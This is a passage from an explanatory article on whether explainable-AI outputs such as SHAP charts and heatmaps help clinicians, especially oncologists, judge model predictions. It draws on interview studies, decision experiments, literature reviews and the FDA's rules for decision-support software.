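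The template is based on expert opinion, and its developers have not yet shown that oncologists who use it make better choices. According to the association's project page, *Improving Molecular Biomarker Reporting*, the working group included a representative of the American Society of Clinical Oncology and plans a survey of how many laboratories adopt the template. AstraZeneca and Daiichi Sankyo, which both sell targeted cancer drugs, provided grant funding.

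### Whether clinicians understand a SHAP chart

Clinicians may want an explanation but be unable to use the one they are given. Between 2022 and 2024, a European research team interviewed 13 clinicians in Austria, Italy and Germany about a tool being developed to detect cachexia early in people with lung cancer, using measurements from their scans. Cachexia is a dangerous loss of muscle, and sometimes fat, that can accompany cancer. Seven clinicians said an explanation was essential, and four said it would be nice to have. One reason they gave was that they would have to explain the treatment to patients.

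The interviewers then showed them a SHAP output for an imaginary patient. It listed the body measurements that had contributed most to the alert, such as the size of particular muscles. Seven clinicians said they were familiar with the measurements, but some knew little more than the names when questioned further. Ten, including the oncologists and palliative care doctors who would have to discuss the diagnosis, said they couldn't use the explanation to judge whether the alert was right. The only two who said they could were nuclear medicine specialists, who work with such scans but rarely meet the patients.

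The inputs caused more of the difficulty than SHAP itself, because a score is hard to interpret when the quantity it describes is unfamiliar. Gene expression models have the same problem. An oncologist who knows what BCL2 does may not know what to make of a high score for ZNF542, one of the platelet genes in the early-detection study by Hajjar and colleagues.

Familiar inputs produce a warmer reception. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed 15 professionals, nearly all of them heart specialists, a model's prediction that a patient's heart failure would soon worsen. The model used seven blood measurements that the participants interpret routinely. Each participant compared three explanations of the same prediction:

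| Explanation | What it shows | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | A bar for each blood measurement | 1.26 |
| Counterfactuals | Small changes in the measurements that would change the prediction | 2.20 |
| Anchors | A rule stating which conditions led to the prediction | 2.53 |

Twelve of the 15 clinicians ranked SHAP first. They liked the colours and bars, which gave them a quick overview. But several had not understood the axis or the units until the interviewer explained them, and one said they did not know what a SHAP value was. The ranking therefore reflects clinicians' preferences after a short explanation, which they may not get in a busy clinic.

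Ten participants also said the SHAP chart agreed with their own judgement. One was pleased to see NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, at the top, where they had expected it. Every participant saw the same case, which two cardiologists had checked beforehand to make sure it was clinically plausible. The interviews therefore can't show what doctors would do with a chart that put an unexpected measurement first, which is when a faithful explanation is most valuable.

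Participants also asked for information that SHAP does not supply, such as the normal range for each measurement and how the measurement had changed, because a steep rise can matter more than a single value. Some thought that counterfactuals could suggest a treatment. This treats a claim about the model as a claim about treatment, and Haas and colleagues warn that such use needs careful limits.

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, a 2025 experiment, tested how readily clinicians accept recommendations from software. Sixty-three surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery made decisions about written cases, then reconsidered them after seeing the software's recommendation. The recommendation appeared alone, with SHAP, or with a clinical explanation, and each format covered six cases. Clinicians accepted the advice more readily with the clinical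 explanation than with either of the other formats. Those who accepted more also tended to rate trust, satisfaction and usability higher.

The decisions did not involve cancer, but the result fits what the heart specialists asked for. It also shows why acceptance is a poor measure of a good explanation, since accepting wrong advice counts as much as accepting right advice. And a clinical explanation, like a language model's citations, can justify the advice without describing how the model reached it.

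### Three experiments that measured decisions

Experiments that compare clinicians' answers with a known outcome give better evidence. Jin and Fatehi asked neurosurgeons to tell glioblastoma, the most aggressive kind of glioma (a brain tumour), from lower-grade gliomas on MRI scans. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, asked doctors to predict whether immunotherapy would control lung cancer.

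| Task | Clinician alone | With the model's prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading gliomas (accuracy) | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Estimating fetal age (average error) | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Predicting control of lung cancer (accuracy) | 57% | Not tested separately | 65% |

In the first two experiments, the prediction produced nearly all of the improvement. The small further gains with explanations were not statistically significant. The third experiment cannot show which part helped.

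Thirty-five neurosurgeons took part in the glioma study, and 29 of them finished all 25 scans. For each scan, a surgeon gave one judgement before seeing the model's prediction, another after seeing it, and a final one after also seeing a heatmap. Jin and Fatehi had compared 16 heatmap methods and chosen the one most faithful to the model, so the disappointing result isn't obviously due to a careless choice of method.

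A better reason may be that the heatmap could add little. The model was right on 22 of the 25 scans (88%), and with its predictions the surgeons were already almost as accurate. To improve on that, an explanation would have to reveal which three predictions were wrong, but the HER2 heatmaps showed that a wrong prediction can come from the right part of the image. The surgeons had also just given an answer when the heatmap appeared, which may have made them reluctant to change it.

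Nicolson and colleagues used a model that estimates fetal age and explains each estimate by matching parts of the image to parts of its training images. In effect, it explains an estimate of about 30 weeks by the fetus's resemblance to a 30-week fetus in the training set. This is closer than a heatmap to how a clinician might reason, but the average result was similar.

Participants varied widely around the average. One agreed with the model 49% of the time with predictions alone and 98% with explanations, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some became more accurate with explanations and others less. Age, experience and prior opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit, so a hospital could not have used them to choose users in advance.

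The researchers measured reliance with a quantity called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

If a clinician first estimates 200 days, the model predicts 220 and the clinician settles on 213, the weight is 13/20, or 0.65. A weight of 0 means the clinician ignored the model, and 1 means they adopted its estimate. The average weight was 0.65 with predictions alone and 0.71 with explanations, a difference that was not significant.

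Giving a model's prediction high weight is desirable only when the prediction is more accurate than the participant's own estimate. Nicolson and colleagues therefore also measured how often reliance was appropriate, meaning that participants relied on the model when it was closer to the truth than they were and did not when it was further away. Reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of estimates with predictions alone and 69.2% with explanations, again not a significant change. Explanations made participants slightly more confident in their own estimates but didn't raise their trust in the model. After the experiment, participants were less comfortable with the idea of using such software in their own practice than before.

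Participants who rated the explanations as helpful tended to see their errors shrink. Nicolson and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Nagendran and colleagues, who found no correlation between how useful clinicians said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced their prescribing. The findings are compatible, because an explanation can influence a decision without improving it, and ten participants are too few to settle the matter. Developers who rely on satisfaction questionnaires can only guess how explanations affect decisions.

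**Lung cancer.** The study by Prelaj and colleagues is the closest of the three to a cancer treatment decision. Ten lung cancer specialists and ten other doctors, including trainees and general oncologists, each assessed ten real patients. They first used the patient's clinical data, blood results and any available images, then saw the model's output with SHAP charts for that patient and for the model as a whole.

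With the tool, the doctors correctly identified 87% of the patients whose cancer the treatment controlled, up from 72%. Their overall accuracy rose from 57% to 65%, but this was no better than predicting success for everyone, since the treatment controlled the cancer in 65 of the 100 patients.

Judging from the figures, the doctors also became no better at recognising patients whom the treatment would fail. Two doctors assessed each patient, so there were 70 assessments of patients whose cancer was not controlled. The doctors got about 20 of these right alone and about 17 with the tool. The tool seems to have made them more optimistic in general. That can still be useful if the main worry is denying a patient a good treatment, but it doesn't help a doctor spare a patient a treatment that won't work.

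Doctors also estimated how long each patient would live, choosing one of five ranges. They chose correctly in 16.5% of assessments without the tool and 22.5% with it, while random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Agreement between specialists and other doctors rose considerably on both tasks. This could mean that both groups became more accurate, or only that they were following the same software.

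Doctors never saw the predictions alone, so the contribution of SHAP is unknown. They also always assessed a patient without the tool first, and a second look might have helped by itself. Prelaj and colleagues plan a randomised trial, which could address the second problem.

### When an explanation makes wrong advice more convincing

An explanation can raise average accuracy while making a model's mistakes harder to resist. Suppose that a model disagrees with a doctor about 30 patients, and that it is right about 20 of them and wrong about ten. The table compares three situations:

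| What the doctor sees | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Net gain in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 12 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 6 |
| An explanation that makes all advice more convincing | 16 of 20 | 8 of 10 | 8 |
| An explanation that helps the doctor spot errors | 16 of 20 | 2 of 10 | 14 |

In an experiment that measured only accuracy, the merely convincing explanation would look like a success, but it helps only if the model is right more often than the doctor. If the model were wrong about 20 of the 30 patients, doctors who followed 60% of its advice would make six fewer correct decisions than they would alone, and those who followed 80% would make eight fewer.

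A model can lose its advantage at a new hospital. The main lung cancer model predicted whether treatment would control the disease with an AUC of 0.71 on data from the centres that supplied its training patients. On patients from the University of Chicago, its AUC was 0.55, barely better than guessing. Its SHAP charts would have looked just as orderly for the Chicago patients, so they would not have alerted clinicians to the drop.

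*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes a "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation can create undeserved trust in the advice. Several experiments support this concern. Haas and colleagues cite one in which radiologists who saw heatmaps diagnosed more accurately than those who saw only the model's output, but overruled the model's errors less often. Nicolson and colleagues cite another in which explanations of wrong predictions made clinicians worse at choosing antidepressants.

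In the lung cancer study, doctors overall adopted 74.5% of the model's correct suggestions. Specialists adopted 72.2% of its incorrect suggestions, and the other doctors adopted 63.6%. The difference between the two groups may be due to chance, but there is no sign that specialists were better at rejecting incorrect suggestions. It is also unclear from this experiment how often the doctors would have followed the same incorrect suggestions without SHAP.

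Part of the problem is that SHAP scores add up whether a prediction is right or wrong, so both explanations look equally complete. The listed factors are often sensible too. In the lung cancer model, they included poor general fitness and cancer that had spread to the liver, bone or brain, which oncologists already associate with a worse outlook. A chart of such factors can reassure a doctor even when the model has weighed them wrongly or lacks the fact that decides the case.

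### How rarely anyone tests explanations

*Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, 2026) reviewed 371 studies published between 2017 and 2024 that applied explainability methods to scans such as CT, MRI and mammograms. In 178 of them (48%), the researchers reported no check of the explanations. The most common check, used in 104 studies, was to ask experts or users, usually whether the explanation looked reasonable. Ten studies relied mainly on quantitative measures, many of which measured the quality of the prediction rather than the explanation. Only 45 studies reported any integration with decision-support software.

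Researchers checked explanations in about three-quarters of the mammography and ultrasound studies, but in fewer than half of those on CT and MRI. SHAP appears often in biomarker research, but fewer than a third of the studies that used it had experts judge whether its results agreed with clinical reasoning.

*A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* cites a smaller review by Mohamed and colleagues that reached similar conclusions. The paper reports that 83% of the 69 cancer studies in that review did not involve clinicians, and 87% lacked a rigorous assessment of the explanations. These percentages depend on which studies a reviewer includes and what counts as an assessment, but both reviews suggest that developers often publish explanations without testing them on their intended users.

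Studies that do involve users tend to be small. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, found 82 such studies across all of medicine, with 34.5 participants on average. About half of the purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer. With so few people, an experiment can detect only large effects, and the variation that Nicolson and colleagues found between clinicians makes detection harder still. Only four of the 82 studies directly compared several explanation methods.

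Evidence about genomic biomarkers is even scarcer. The review by Fotopoulos covers radiology but not tissue slides or molecular data. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues sort studies by data format, such as tables or images, so their counts don't show how many involved genes. Their list of decision-support studies has ten in cancer imaging and six in other areas of oncology, so few of them could be about genomics.

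The experiments on decisions did not test explanations based on genomic data either. The glioma and ultrasound studies used images. Prelaj and colleagues had sequencing results for 1,723 of their 2,396 patients, but the tool they gave doctors used clinical and blood data, with the protein PD-L1 as its main tumour marker. Any claim that a SHAP ranking of genes or a list of pathway scores would improve an oncologist's choice of drug therefore rests largely on extrapolation from other tasks. The cachexia interviews suggest that explanations based on unfamiliar genes would be harder to use than those based on blood results.

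### The FDA's test for decision-support software

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from the FDA's rules for medical devices. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient.

A system that recommends encorafenib plus cetuximab and links to the BEACON trial arguably meets this condition, because an oncologist can read the trial. A score computed from 15,000 genes is much harder to review, even with a SHAP chart. The chart shows which genes raised or lowered the score but gives the oncologist no way to judge whether the score is right.

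Software that meets the review condition can still fall outside the exemption, which excludes software that analyses a medical image or a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device. A model that analyses a scan or a digital tissue slide therefore remains a medical device, however good its explanations are. The Act does not mention genomic data by name. Software that turns a sequencing machine's raw signal into a list of variants seems to fall under the exclusion, while software that looks up matching drugs from a finished report is more likely to qualify for the exemption. It is less clear whether a model that computes a new score from many expression values qualifies. That depends on how the FDA interprets the Act in its guidance, which it can revise without a change in the law.

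Whether clinicians can use an explanation to check a model's output also depends on their role. Two nuclear medicine specialists said they could use SHAP output to check a cachexia alert, but the same output did not help the doctors who would treat the patient.
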